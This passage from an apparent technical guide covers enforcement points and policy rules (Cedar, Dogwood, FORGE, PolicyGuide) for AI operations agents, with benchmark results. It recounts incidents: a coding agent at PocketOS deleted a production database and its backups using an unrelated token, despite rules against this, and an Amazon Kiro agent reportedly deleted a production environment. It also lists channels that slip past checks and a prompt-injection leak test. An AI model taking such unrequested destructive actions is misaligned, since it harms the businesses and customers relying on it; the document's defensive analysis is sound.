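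Amazon attributed the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the interruption was brief, affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and prompted no customer enquiries. AWS told The Decoder that the region was in mainland China. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS entirely false. As TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a production environment, so that detail rests on the newspaper's anonymous sources.

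The argument over whether to blame AI has continued. According to Fortune (2026), internal Amazon documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and CNBC reported that the reference disappeared before a meeting about them. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it.

According to the newspaper's account of the December interruption, Kiro acted with an engineer's full permissions. Amazon says the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. In either case, giving the agent a separate role without the right to delete a production environment would have stopped the reported deletion. Mandatory peer review, which Amazon introduced afterwards, might also have stopped it.

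Amazon pointed out that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. But users configure which actions Kiro can take, so they control the check on their own work. Amazon didn't say in its statement how the change reached the service, so outsiders can't tell whether a gateway would have received the request.

An agent changes the risk more than Amazon suggests when it points out, fairly, that a person could have made the same mistake. An engineer with an unnecessary permission to delete an environment may go for years without using it. An agent looking for any route to a working system is more likely to try it, and Fisher and Galluzzo expect agents to pursue several paths to a goal in ways that are hard to predict. Permissions that were harmless in practice may need review before an agent inherits them.

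### The deleted database at PocketOS

On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and the cloud provider Railway hosted the database. PocketOS's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives the following sequence:

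1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it found that a credential didn't match.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of storage. Nobody had asked for a deletion.
3. It looked for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent a deletion request straight to Railway's API. The API asked for no confirmation and deleted the production volume together with the backups stored in it. This took nine seconds.

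The newest backup PocketOS could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars that the rental firms had no bookings for, and Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway later recovered the data, as Crane confirmed on April 27 (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026). Earlier accounts, including Crane's own and Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026), describe the loss as permanent. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps off-site disaster backups for every customer and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. The data presumably came from one of these backups, though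 he doesn't say so outright.

Railway's account confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine, that the token gave access to everything in the account, and that the API carried out the deletion at once. The staging task, the mismatched credential, the unrelated file and the nine seconds come from Crane. Abdelwahab repeats that nobody told the agent to delete a database, but he gives no separate evidence.

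The explanation of why the agent did this is even weaker. When Crane asked it afterwards, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Many readers took this as a confession. Like any explanation an agent writes after acting, it may be inaccurate, and Crane's post includes no trace of the session to check it against.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered tokens limited to a workspace, a project or a single environment, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right. The narrower tokens, as he describes them, limit where a token works. A token for changing a production service's domains has to work in production, so it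 could still have deleted a production volume unless it was also limited to certain types of operation. Railway's fourth option, meant for third-party apps, has more detailed permissions.

Keeping the token away from the agent would have been a more dependable control. If PocketOS had run the agent in a container with only the files and staging credentials it needed, the agent's search would have found no credentials that worked in production. PocketOS had also included rules against destructive commands in the agent's instructions, but these did not stop it.

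An enforcement point might also have stopped the deletion, depending on its position. The agent used a command-line program to contact Railway directly, so a gateway in front of its tool servers would not have received the request. Blocking direct outgoing connections would have stopped the request. A check in the harness could have held the command before it ran, if the agent ran it through the harness.

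Railway has since changed its API to delay deletions by 48 hours, as its dashboard already did. A delay would have let PocketOS cancel the deletion that afternoon, though it would not have stopped the request. It also protects every customer, including those who have not considered where to put an enforcement point.

### Five positions for an enforcement point

Credentials are too coarse to enforce many rules. A credential can permit restarts of `checkout-api`, but it usually can't limit them to two an hour while a ticket is open. For a rule like this, the policy engine needs the relevant facts from an enforcement point, and the facts available depend heavily on where that point sits.

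**A gateway** receives the whole request, including the tool's name and arguments, so it can distinguish a restart of the checkout service from a restart of the payroll system. It receives nothing from a tool server that runs on the agent's machine and communicates over a local connection, or from a script that opens its own connection to the internet.

**A gateway with blocked egress** adds a network barrier that blocks outgoing connections from the agent's machine unless they go to the gateway or another approved address, such as the model vendor's. The barrier stops harmless and harmful connections alike, without checking them against policy rules. A company can also route local tool servers through the gateway so that the same rules apply to their calls.

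**The harness** has more information about the agent's work. It applies its permission settings before it runs a tool, wherever that tool is, and can match each call to its session and task. It also handles the command that starts a subprocess (another program launched by the agent). To place checks here, the company needs to control the harness and prevent the agent's account from changing the settings.

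**An in-process engine** is a separate policy engine built into the harness program. The harness consults it for every tool call it dispatches. An administrator can use the engine to write detailed rules about argument values, whereas a harness may offer only a few general permission modes.

**The operating-system kernel** handles programs' requests to open files, start other programs or use the network, so a check there can cover a script's actions as well as the tool call that started the script. *ActPlane*, a policy engine that works in the Linux kernel, applies its rules to the agent and every process it starts, directly or indirectly. A privileged program loads the company's rules before the agent starts, and the agent can't weaken them.

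A check in the kernel has the least information about what an action means. It can detect that the agent's process has connected to the firewall's management address, but not whether the request blocks three addresses or opens the internal network. It can't inspect file contents either. *ActPlane* examined the instruction files that 64 popular software projects had written for coding agents and found 1,361 rules. Only 45 percent were enforceable at the kernel, while 38 percent required looking inside files, and the rest concerned matters such as reasoning or style. These were rules for writing software, so the proportions would differ for an operations agent. The kernel check also has to run on the same machine as the agent, which rules it out for most agents that a vendor hosts.

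### What guardscope measured

A company that installs one of these controls needs to know how many of the agent's channels the control covers. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, listed 15 channels by tracing how actions take effect in existing harnesses. They then worked out which channels cross an enforcement point in each of eight designs, including one with no control. Two AI models helped to propose and review the list, and another team might well divide the channels differently.

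| Position | Channels checked, of 15 | Information available to the check |
|---|---:|---|
| Plain gateway | 1 | Full content of calls to remote tool servers |
| Gateway with blocked egress | 1, with direct connections blocked | The same |
| Gateway with blocked egress and local tool servers routed through it | 3, with direct connections blocked | The same, for local tool servers as well |
| Harness permissions | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session |
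| Harness permissions plus a gateway | 5 | Both of the above |
| In-process engine | 5 | Argument values |
| Kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses and process history, but no tool or session identity |

These counts come from analyzing the designs and leave out channels whose coverage depends on how a company sets up its system. For example, a tool may call a second tool server, and a gateway can check that call only if the tool routes it through the gateway. The paper is also slightly inconsistent about harness permissions. It lists arguments among the information available to them but elsewhere says a permission mode can't inspect arguments, so a buyer should find out whether a particular harness can apply rules to them.

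Five channels cross no enforcement point below the kernel:

- file and network operations that the harness program performs itself
- requests to another service on the same machine, which acts on them or passes them on
- jobs for a scheduler or similar service to run later
- processes that continue after the tool call that started them has ended
- requests that a tool server sends back to the harness

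Some of these are ordinary in IT operations. For example, an agent might use a scheduler to time a restart for four in the morning, when few customers are shopping. Adding a gateway on top of the harness's permissions doesn't help with any of the five, because it only gives the policy engine more information about calls that the harness already checks.

Toyoda and colleagues then tested the designs with a fixed set of 15 actions. Seven were tool calls, and the other eight were file writes, program starts, direct network connections and attempts to read credentials. Test software replayed the same actions through a real harness each time, without a language model, so that differences in the results came from the controls. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what actually happened, and the researchers compared this with the control's records. They began each run only after the control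 had refused a forbidden action and recorded the refusal, because a control that has started may not yet be working.

The plain gateway, a component of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, recorded decisions only for calls to remote tool servers. When local tool servers were routed through the gateway, it recorded decisions for their calls too. Blocking outbound traffic stopped both direct network connections, which the kernel sensor confirmed. The harness permissions and the in-process engine covered all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions.

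For the kernel position, the researchers tested ActPlane. It checked 7 of the 15 actions, allowing six and stopping one. It did not check the seven tool calls or one of the direct network connections. This result counts test actions, while the figure of 13 counts channels, but together they still point to a gap between what a kernel check could cover and what ActPlane covers. A kernel product attaches its checks to particular operations, and any operation without a check passes through.

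The results suggest that harness permissions and ActPlane would be useful together. Harness permissions covered the seven tool calls, and ActPlane covered seven of the other eight actions. The researchers didn't run the combination, but it would have covered 14 of the 15 actions if the two hadn't interfered with each other. A benchmark by ActPlane's own developers gives some further support for a kernel check. In it, ActPlane resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many rule violations as the alternatives they tested, which included a prompt filter and pattern matching on tool calls.

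The test actions used only four of the 15 channels: calls to remote tool servers, calls to local tool servers, operations by the harness program itself, and direct network connections. The paper's claims about the other 11 are predictions, including those about four of the five channels that cross no check below the kernel. The fifth was tested, but its place in that group is also open to question. The paper's example is a coding agent's built-in tool for reading and editing files, and a harness could plausibly ask permission before running such a tool.

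ActPlane loaded on only one of the three kernel versions the researchers tried. They tested a second harness only with the plain gateway, where it gave the same counts. More importantly, an action counts as checked if a control evaluated it, even if the control made the wrong decision. A gateway that approves every firewall change would get the same coverage score as one with sensible rules. Toyoda and colleagues acknowledge this, and a buyer should remember it when a vendor advertises a coverage score.

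### Choosing positions for the remediation agent

The shop can make the choice in the following order. The early steps reduce the number of channels that the later steps have to cover.

1. **List each effect and where it happens.** The agent reads from a log service, restarts a service in production and adds firewall proposals to a queue. All three effects happen on other machines. A kernel check on the agent's machine would register little more than network connections, so the shop should prefer a position that receives the full request.

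2. **Remove the channels the agent doesn't need.** Three tools are enough for this agent. It needs no general shell command, no access to a scheduler and no ability to start other agents. The harness should run in a container under its own account, with only its own files. If engineers later want the agent to run diagnostic scripts, they should come back to this step, because the new tool will bring several channels with it.

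3. **Keep the credentials off the agent's machine.** The tool servers can hold them, or obtain a short-lived one for each call. A request that reaches the production systems by some other route then arrives without a valid credential. The tool servers now act with authority of their own, so they should accept calls only from the gateway, and each call should carry the agent's identity and the ticket number. Otherwise the shop has moved the confused deputy from the agent to the tool server.

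4. **Put one gateway in front of all the tool servers and block other outgoing connections.** The exception is the connection to the model vendor. If a tool server has to run locally, the shop should route it through the gateway too. For an agent with three tools and no shell, this position receives everything the agent is supposed to do.

5. **Check that each rule has the facts it needs.** The gateway receives the name of the service to restart, and the policy engine can ask the ticket system whether the incident is still open. A rule that depends on what the agent read earlier in the session may need information that only the harness has. The shop should add a check in the harness for such a rule, and can leave it out if there are none.

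6. **Consider the kernel if the agent must run commands or scripts.** The shop should then combine a kernel check with harness permissions, since the kernel can't link an operation to a tool or a session. It also has to confirm that the product works on its version of the kernel and which operations the product covers. If a vendor hosts the harness, the shop may be unable to install a check in either place. It would have to rely on narrow permissions and on gateways in front of the tools it hosts itself, which is a reason to give such an agent less to do.

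7. **Test every remaining channel against an independent record.** An engineer can create a dummy service, forbid the agent's account to restart it, and send the restart request through each channel in turn. The dummy service's own log will show whether it restarted, whatever the policy layer has recorded. The shop should repeat the test whenever it updates the harness or adds a tool. If it finds a channel that it can neither check nor remove, somebody with authority over the production systems should decide whether the agent may run at all, and put their name to the decision.

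## Writing rules for single actions and for sequences of actions

An enforcement point can hold a restart call, but the policy engine can decide on it only if the shop has written its rules in a form a program can evaluate. Most company rules are written for people who already know what the author meant. An engineer can follow "Restart the checkout service during an incident, but don't keep doing it", but for a program to apply it, the rule must specify which agent may do this, which services count, how to detect an incident, and how many restarts are too many.

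### From a written rule to a Cedar rule

Suppose the shop's more exact rule is that the remediation agent may restart the checkout or cart service in production while an incident ticket is open, at most twice an hour. The policy engine needs a fact to check each part of the rule.

| Part of the rule | Fact the engine needs | Source of the fact |
|---|---|---|
| The remediation agent | Identity of the caller | The agent's credential |
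| may restart | Name of the tool | The tool call |
| the checkout or cart service in production | Arguments | The tool call |
| while an incident ticket is open | Current status of the ticket | The ticket system |
| at most twice an hour | Number of recent restarts | A record of earlier calls |

Everything except the hourly limit fits in a rule about a single call. Cedar, an open-source language for authorisation rules that AWS developed, is one way to write it. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a policy engine that evaluates Cedar rules at a gateway in front of an agent's tools. The shop's rule might look like this:

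```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"remediation-agent",
  action == Action::"restart_service",
  resource == Gateway::"shop-operations"
)
when {
  ["checkout-api", "cart-api"].contains(context.input.service) &&
  context.input.environment == "production" &&
  context.ticket_status == "open"
};
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, the resource is the gateway that receives it, and `context` holds the arguments and any other facts the gateway supplies. Cedar denies a request unless some rule permits it, and a matching `forbid` rule overrides every `permit`.

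At 02:14 the agent asks to restart `checkout-api` in production. The ticket is open and every condition is true, so the engine returns allow. An engineer closes the ticket at 03:40. When the agent sends the same call at 04:05, the last condition is false and no other rule permits the call, so the engine returns deny. Cedar has no "ask" decision, so a company that wants one has to build it around the engine, for example with a rule that requires a recorded approval.

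The ticket's status must come from the ticket system, because if it were an argument of the tool call, the agent could write "open" regardless of the real status. According to AWS, an ordinary Cedar rule in its AgentCore product can use a tool's input parameters but not outside facts such as the ticket's status. With AgentCore, the shop would have to check the ticket another way, such as with a rule about an earlier ticket lookup.

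Translating even a simple written rule into code can change its meaning. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* turns a written refund limit of "$500 or less" into a Cedar rule with the condition `amount < 500`, which excludes a refund of exactly $500. AgentCore can draft rules from plain English, and AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes automated checks that flag a draft as too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. Such checks can find a condition that is never true, but only someone at the company can say whether a $500 refund should be allowed.

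Cedar rules can also control what a script does as it runs, which a check on the tool call reveals very little about. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes an open-source runtime whose scripts can access the machine only through operations that the runtime provides, and the runtime checks each operation against a Cedar policy. If the shop's engineers want the agent to run diagnostic scripts, this runtime would be much safer than a general shell command.

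### Violations that exist only across steps

The Cedar rule can't express the hourly limit on restarts. Cedar evaluates each request without regard to earlier ones, so it treats the third restart in an hour the same as the first.

Data leaks raise the same difficulty. Suppose the shop gives its agent two more tools, one to read records of failed payments and one to email the hosting supplier. The agent needs the first to work out why payments fail and the second to report faults in the supplier's network, so separate rules for each tool would permit both. But if the agent reads customers' payment records and then emails the supplier, it may send personal data to another company.

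Forbidding either tool would stop the leak but make the agent less useful. Scanning the email for card numbers would help, but it would miss a leak in ordinary prose, such as a description of one customer's purchases. The policy layer has to take into account what the agent read before proposing the email.

Kaptein and colleagues give a general account of such rules. They define a policy as a function:

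```
π(A, P, s*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1
```

`A` is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose and risk class. `P` is the list of steps the agent has completed, `s*` is the action it proposes, and `Σ` is information the organisation keeps about all its agents. The result is the probability that the proposed action would violate the policy.

Some rules need all four. The paper's example is a bank that must keep its advisers' confidential deal information away from its traders. If one agent has read deal data and then asks an agent on the trading side for help, neither agent's history contains a violation. The engine needs the shared record `Σ` to detect that the request crosses the barrier between advisers and traders.

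Access control is a special case in which the function uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. It returns 0 if the agent may use that tool and 1 otherwise. The shop's Cedar rule also uses the arguments and the ticket's status, but not the agent's earlier steps.

Instructions in a prompt are not a policy in this sense at all, because nothing evaluates the proposed action against them.

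### A worked sequence with scores

The engine evaluates every policy and combines the scores into one:

```
v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)
```

The engine then compares the score `v` with thresholds that the company sets. If the score is low, the engine allows the action. If it is in the middle range, the engine "steers", which means it pauses the task and may add a hint to the agent's context, alert somebody or request approval. If the score is high, the engine blocks the action and ends the task.

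The aim is to get as much useful work as possible from all the company's agents while keeping the expected number of violations within a set limit. If the aim were only to limit violations, an engine that blocked every action would achieve it.

Two of the paper's example policies are enough for the shop's case. The data policy scores only actions that send information outside. Its score is the highest sensitivity level the agent has read so far, divided by the highest possible level, here 4. The length policy's score rises steadily with the number of completed steps and reaches 1 at a maximum, here 20 steps. Suppose the shop lets scores below 0.3 pass and blocks scores of 0.8 or more.

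| Proposed action | Highest sensitivity read so far | Steps completed | Data score | Length score | Combined score | Decision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Search the service log (level 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| Email the supplier | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.29 | Pass |
| Read the payment records (level 3) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Pass |
| Email the supplier again | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.79 | Steer |

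For the last row, the calculation is 1 − 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.7875. The two emails could have identical text, and access control would allow both.

To do this, the engine keeps a few values for each task, such as the highest sensitivity level, the number of steps and whether anyone has given approval. It updates them after each step, so it doesn't have to reread the whole history. Kaptein and colleagues show that such a record holds everything their example policies need from the earlier steps, so relying on it doesn't reduce accuracy.

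The combined score is harder to defend. If the agent had searched the log once more before the last email, the length score would have been 0.20 and the combined score exactly 0.80, so the engine would have ended the task because of a harmless search. Ten policies that each return 0.1 give a combined score of 0.65. The formula gives a true probability only if the policies' violations are independent, and violations of two rules that both react to outgoing email are not.

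Kaptein and colleagues present no experiments. They describe an implementation by Kyvvu, a company where two of them work. Its scores are severity ratings that nobody has compared with actual violations, so they are not really probabilities yet. Kaptein and colleagues also expect most practical policies to return only 0 or 1. In that case the combined score is 1 whenever any policy returns 1, which is the same as letting any `forbid` rule override the others. A company can therefore adopt the four inputs and the compact record, which are the useful part of the paper, and leave out the probabilities.

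### Sequence rules in Dogwood

AWS released an open-source language for such rules, Dogwood, in the summer of 2026. It extends Cedar with conditions on earlier events, and every valid Cedar rule is also a valid Dogwood rule. In AgentCore, the shop could forbid the risky email like this:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Ops___email_supplier",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
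)
when temporal {
  formerly within 24h
    AgentCore::Action::"Ops___read_payment_records"::request{
      eventResource: resource
    }
};
```

The gateway's name stands in for a longer identifier. The rule blocks an email to the supplier if the agent asked to read payment records in the same session within the past 24 hours. Dogwood can also count events, add up amounts and require that nothing has cancelled an earlier event. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* uses these features for approvals that work only once, spending limits and results that expire after a few minutes. The shop can write its limit of two restarts an hour as a count.

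The rule matches `request` events. AgentCore records a request when it authorises a call and a response shortly after the call succeeds. If the shop's rule matched responses instead, the agent might send its email after the read succeeded but before AgentCore recorded the response.

InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) gives another example from AWS's announcement. An agent with a $5,000 limit attempts three $2,000 transfers at the same time. A rule that adds up responses allows all three because no responses have arrived yet, while a rule that adds up requests denies the third.

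Some rules have to match responses instead of requests. For example, if a rule that forbids a second transfer within a minute of the last one matched requests, each transfer would count as its own predecessor, and the engine would deny every transfer.

The history also ends with the session, and conditions can't look back further than 24 hours. AWS warns that the caller supplies the session's identifier, so a caller can reset every count by starting a new session. The shop's harness should set one identifier per incident, and the agent should have no way to change it.

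Dogwood rules are also harder to check than ordinary Cedar rules, because AWS's automated analysis doesn't work on conditions about earlier events. According to InfoQ, this is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. A company may therefore want to keep as many rules as it can in Cedar and use Dogwood only for rules that depend on earlier events.

### FORGE and the influence of earlier events

An earlier event may have nothing to do with the action that follows it. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present FORGE, a policy layer that records which events could have influenced which. Its event graph has a node for each message, tool call and result, and an edge from each event to the later ones that used it. Before an action runs, FORGE follows the edges backwards and applies rules in Datalog, a logic language from database research.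 The shop's email rule would take three lines:

```
HasPaymentData(e) :- PaymentRecord(e).
HasPaymentData(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), HasPaymentData(f).
Deny(a)           :- EmailToSupplier(a), HasPaymentData(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". An event has payment data if it is a payment record, or if it depends on an event that has payment data. FORGE applies the second line repeatedly, so it can follow the data from a record to one agent's summary, then to another agent's email. Any denial overrides permission, as in Cedar.

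The graph is most useful when several agents or tasks run in parallel, because FORGE can distinguish the agent that received the payment data from the one that didn't. It helps less with a single agent, because FORGE treats everything the model writes as dependent on everything in its context. Every email after the payment search therefore counts as carrying payment data, as in the Dogwood rule.

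In another FORGE example, a coding agent may publish its changes only after a security scan has passed. FORGE checks that each edit came before a passing scan, so the agent can't satisfy the rule by scanning first and editing afterwards. An IT department could require a configuration test in the same way.

In a small test, Palumbo and colleagues asked an agent running GPT-4.1-mini to summarise a document that contained a prompt injection. With only a written instruction against leaking data, the agent sent secret merger plans to the attacker in all five trials. With FORGE, it sent them in none of the trials and still completed the harmless task every time.

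### When blocking an action helps the agent succeed

On the customer-service benchmark tau2-Bench, a policy layer often made agents more successful, even though it restricted what they could do. The benchmark gives an agent a long written policy, tools that change a simulated company's records, and a simulated customer. In the airline tasks, the tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the policy forbids. If the agent cancels a booking that it shouldn't, the records are wrong and the task fails. Blocking the cancellation gives the agent a chance to do something else.

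Palumbo and colleagues translated the airline and retail policies into Datalog and ran every task four times with each of three models. The agents had the written policy in both conditions. FORGE denied at least one call in 68 of 600 airline runs, and 52 of those 68 runs still succeeded. The most common reasons for denial included cancellations that the policy didn't allow and checked bags that the customer hadn't requested.

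Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, used a much simpler method on the airline tasks, with four short Python checks that they call gates. Before a tool changed anything, the gates compared the call with the current records and either let it through or returned a reason for refusing it. One gate refused cancellations that failed the airline's conditions on fares, timing and insurance.

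| Control | Model | Tasks | Success without control | Success with control |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| FORGE | Claude Opus 4.5 | Airline | 78.5% | 86.0% |
| FORGE | GPT-5.2 | Airline | 63.0% | 77.5% |
| FORGE | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Airline | 82.5% | 81.0% |
| FORGE | Average of all three | Retail | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Four gates | GPT-4o mini | Airline | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Four gates | GPT-5.2 | Airline | 61.2% | 71.6% |

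The gains depend heavily on how often a model makes forbidden calls. FORGE blocked something in 19 of the 50 airline tasks with GPT-5.2, 12 with Claude and only 2 with Gemini. Across those 33 combinations of task and model, the success rate was 38.6 percent without FORGE and 69.7 percent with it. In the other 117, it was 84.8 percent either way, so the small fall for Gemini is probably due to chance. All these models are older than the best ones of late 2026, which would have less to gain from FORGE if they make fewer forbidden calls.

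Reddy and colleagues found the same pattern. With GPT-4o mini, success rose from 13.8 to 33.1 percent on the 26 tasks where a gate refused something. On the other tasks it rose by five percentage points, which could be due to chance. The overall gain appeared again when they repeated the experiment with new random seeds and three times as many runs. They did not repeat the GPT-5.2 experiment, but its result is close to what Palumbo and colleagues found for that model with different software.

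The gates helped because so many failures were silent. In 78 percent of GPT-4o mini's failures, no tool had returned an error, so neither the agent nor an operator reading the transcript had any sign that the records were wrong. A customer also can't get past a gate by lying. In one task where the customer lies about a booking to get a cancellation, runs with the gates succeeded 16 times out of 16, and runs without them succeeded at most once in 16.

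However, almost all the benefit came from the cancellation gate. Reddy and colleagues compared each refusal with the correct solution to the task. All 161 refusals by the cancellation gate were justified, compared with only 2 of 42 by a gate on baggage changes. In a larger set of five gates, removing any gate except the cancellation gate slightly improved the results.

Gates added little where the tools already enforced the policy. On eight retail tasks, where most forbidden calls return an error, success fell from 62.5 to 57.8 percent with gates. The drop could be chance, but one gate had a bug that made it refuse calls the agent had already corrected.

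Refusal doesn't guarantee recovery either. On one airline task the agent kept running into the same gate and failed all five times.

Reddy and colleagues didn't test the block separately from the explanation the agent receives with it, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from each. They also didn't try emphasizing the same rules more in the prompt, and they wrote and tested the gates on the same tasks. The obvious lesson for the shop is to put a rule inside the restart tool if it can, and to explain each refusal in terms the agent can act on.

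### Procedures that involve more than tool calls

Some company rules prescribe a whole procedure. The shop might require its agent to confirm a diagnosis, save a copy of the service's memory, restart the service and then check that payments work. A rule on the restart call can require that the copy be saved first. But if the agent skips the diagnosis and tells an engineer to reboot a router by hand, there may be no tool call for a rule to check.

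Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) state formally in *POLICYGUIDE* that a check run only on certain actions can guarantee that an agent follows a procedure only if every possible first departure from the procedure is one of those actions. Telecom support, also part of tau2-Bench, does not meet this condition. The agent has to diagnose the fault, tell the customer what to do with their phone and verify the result, and much of this takes place in conversation. More than half of the telecom policy's requirements concern the order of steps, compared with fewer than one in twenty in the airline and retail policies.

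PolicyGuide uses a language model to turn the written policy into a workflow graph, in which each node is a step with a completion condition. The researchers check the graph by hand. During a conversation, a separate verifier model runs after each customer message. It finds the agent's place in the graph, stops at the first step whose condition isn't met, and sends the agent that step's requirements. Ordinary code stores the position between turns. A customer's statement can establish what they want, but confirming that they are eligible for it requires a tool result.

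With GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier, the probability that all four attempts at a task succeeded rose from 0.42 to 0.62 on average. In telecom it rose from 0.19 to 0.61, while a check on record-changing calls alone, also by Kang and colleagues, reached only 0.20. In retail, the improvement from 0.60 to 0.61 was too small to distinguish from chance.

The researchers then tested PolicyGuide with parts of it removed. The figures below again give the chance that all four attempts at a task succeed, using a subset of 40 tasks each for retail and telecom.

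| What the agent worked with | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The written policy | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| The workflow graph in its own instructions | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| A separate verifier using the written policy | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| A separate verifier using the graph | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

Giving the agent the graph was not enough, and in retail it made results worse. The verifier did much better with the graph than with the policy text. PolicyGuide's gain on the retail subset nearly disappears across all 114 retail tasks.

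An agent can reach the correct result by a poor procedure. Kang and colleagues wrote a separate list of the steps that each telecom task requires and checked 160 runs against it. With PolicyGuide, 56.2 percent of runs reached the correct result by the correct steps, compared with 17.5 percent without it.

PolicyGuide advises more than it enforces. It removes only the first unauthorised attempt to change a record after each customer message, so an agent that ignores the advice can repeat the call and make the change. If the verifier fails, the conversation continues without it. The verifier can also misjudge a step, and it costs about $0.40 per conversation. A company could use a guide like this for procedure and still use fixed rules to block the few calls that must never go through.

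### How rules go wrong

A missing rule is hard to notice because the policy layer records no violations of it. The airline and retail policies in tau2-Bench both require agents to make one tool call at a time. Palumbo and colleagues left this rule out of their Datalog version, and with FORGE running, agents made several calls at once in 34 percent of the airline turns that used tools. Their airline rules also accept a customer's confirmation from anywhere earlier in the conversation, so a "yes" about one booking could authorize a change to another.

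The benchmark's scoring also has gaps. In 17 retail runs without FORGE, the agent looked up products before it had verified the customer's identity, and 13 of those runs received full marks. To find such gaps, someone has to compare a sample of complete traces with the written policy, including traces in which the policy layer blocked nothing.

A typing error can have the same effect as a missing rule. According to Cedar's reference guide, checking a policy for errors before using it is optional. If a `forbid` rule refers to a field that doesn't exist, Cedar skips that rule when making a decision. The shop should reject any rule that fails the check.

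Rules can also conflict. In Cedar, a `forbid` overrides any `permit`, so if the shop forbids all production changes over a holiday weekend, its agent can't restart a broken checkout service. That conflict at least shows up as a denial, but a conflict between permissions doesn't, because one matching `permit` is enough to allow an action. If a colleague later permits restarts for a new agent and forgets to name that agent in the rule, the remediation agent can restart anything, even without an open ticket. Limits that must always hold are safer as `forbid` rules.

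Sometimes the original sentence is ambiguous. "Twice an hour" could mean twice between two and three o'clock or twice in any 60 minutes, and it leaves unclear whether a failed restart counts. Dogwood's time windows move with the current request, so the shop would get a limit of two in any 60 minutes even if it meant the other.

Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every requirement in the written policy has a rule in the translated version, and that every rule comes from a written requirement. A phrase such as "unless the change is urgent" may have no exact translation. The organization can define the phrase or leave the decision to a person.

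Even a well-written rule gives the wrong answer if it relies on outdated facts. The gateway may hold a copy of the ticket's status from before the ticket closed. Updates to Kyvvu's shared record take a moment to reach all parts of the system, and Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that Kyvvu may miss violations when many agents act at once.

AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that when a rule about earlier events is added or changed, AgentCore ends all active sessions on that policy engine and starts the next session with an empty history. If the harness carries the conversation over, the model may still have the payment records in its context while the policy engine has no record that the agent read them.

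Blocking too much is easier to notice, because agents fail at tasks they used to complete and people complain. Palumbo and colleagues compared two sets of rules for an agent running GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks. Without either set of rules, attacks succeeded in 14.1 percent of runs, and the agent completed 83.7 percent of its tasks when nobody attacked it.

A strict policy refused any consequential action once the agent had read untrusted material. It cut successful attacks to 0.6 percent, but it also cut completed tasks to 33.2 percent. A more detailed policy checked whether the user had requested the action and where its arguments came from. Under this policy, attacks succeeded in 0.9 percent of runs and the agent completed 62.5 percent of its tasks, about a quarter fewer than it could otherwise complete.

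Shadow mode would reveal many of these faults, but only in situations that arise while it runs. The shop should also write test cases for each rule, some that the rule must allow and some that it must deny, and run them whenever a rule changes.

| Test case | Correct decision | Likely fault if the decision is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Restart `checkout-api` in production with a ticket open | Allow | A misspelt name, or a conflicting `forbid` |
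| The same call a minute after the ticket closes | Deny | An old copy of the ticket's status |
| Three restart calls at the same moment | Allow two, deny one | The limit counts responses |
| Email the supplier after reading only the service log | Allow | A rule that treats every log as confidential |
| Email the supplier after reading payment records | Deny | A missing sequence rule |
| The same email after a rule change ends the session | Deny | The engine lost the history, but the model kept the data |

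AgentCore's session rules can't pass the last test by themselves. The harness also has to restart the agent with an empty context whenever the policy session ends, even if the agent then has to repeat part of the diagnosis.

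## Sending risky actions to a human or a checking model

A fixed rule can settle a case when the policy engine can look up every fact the rule needs. This is true of the shop's restart rule but not of the firewall proposal. The shop wants to block automated traffic without blocking customers, and nothing in the request shows which addresses belong to which. Someone has to weigh the log lines against the orders the shop might lose.

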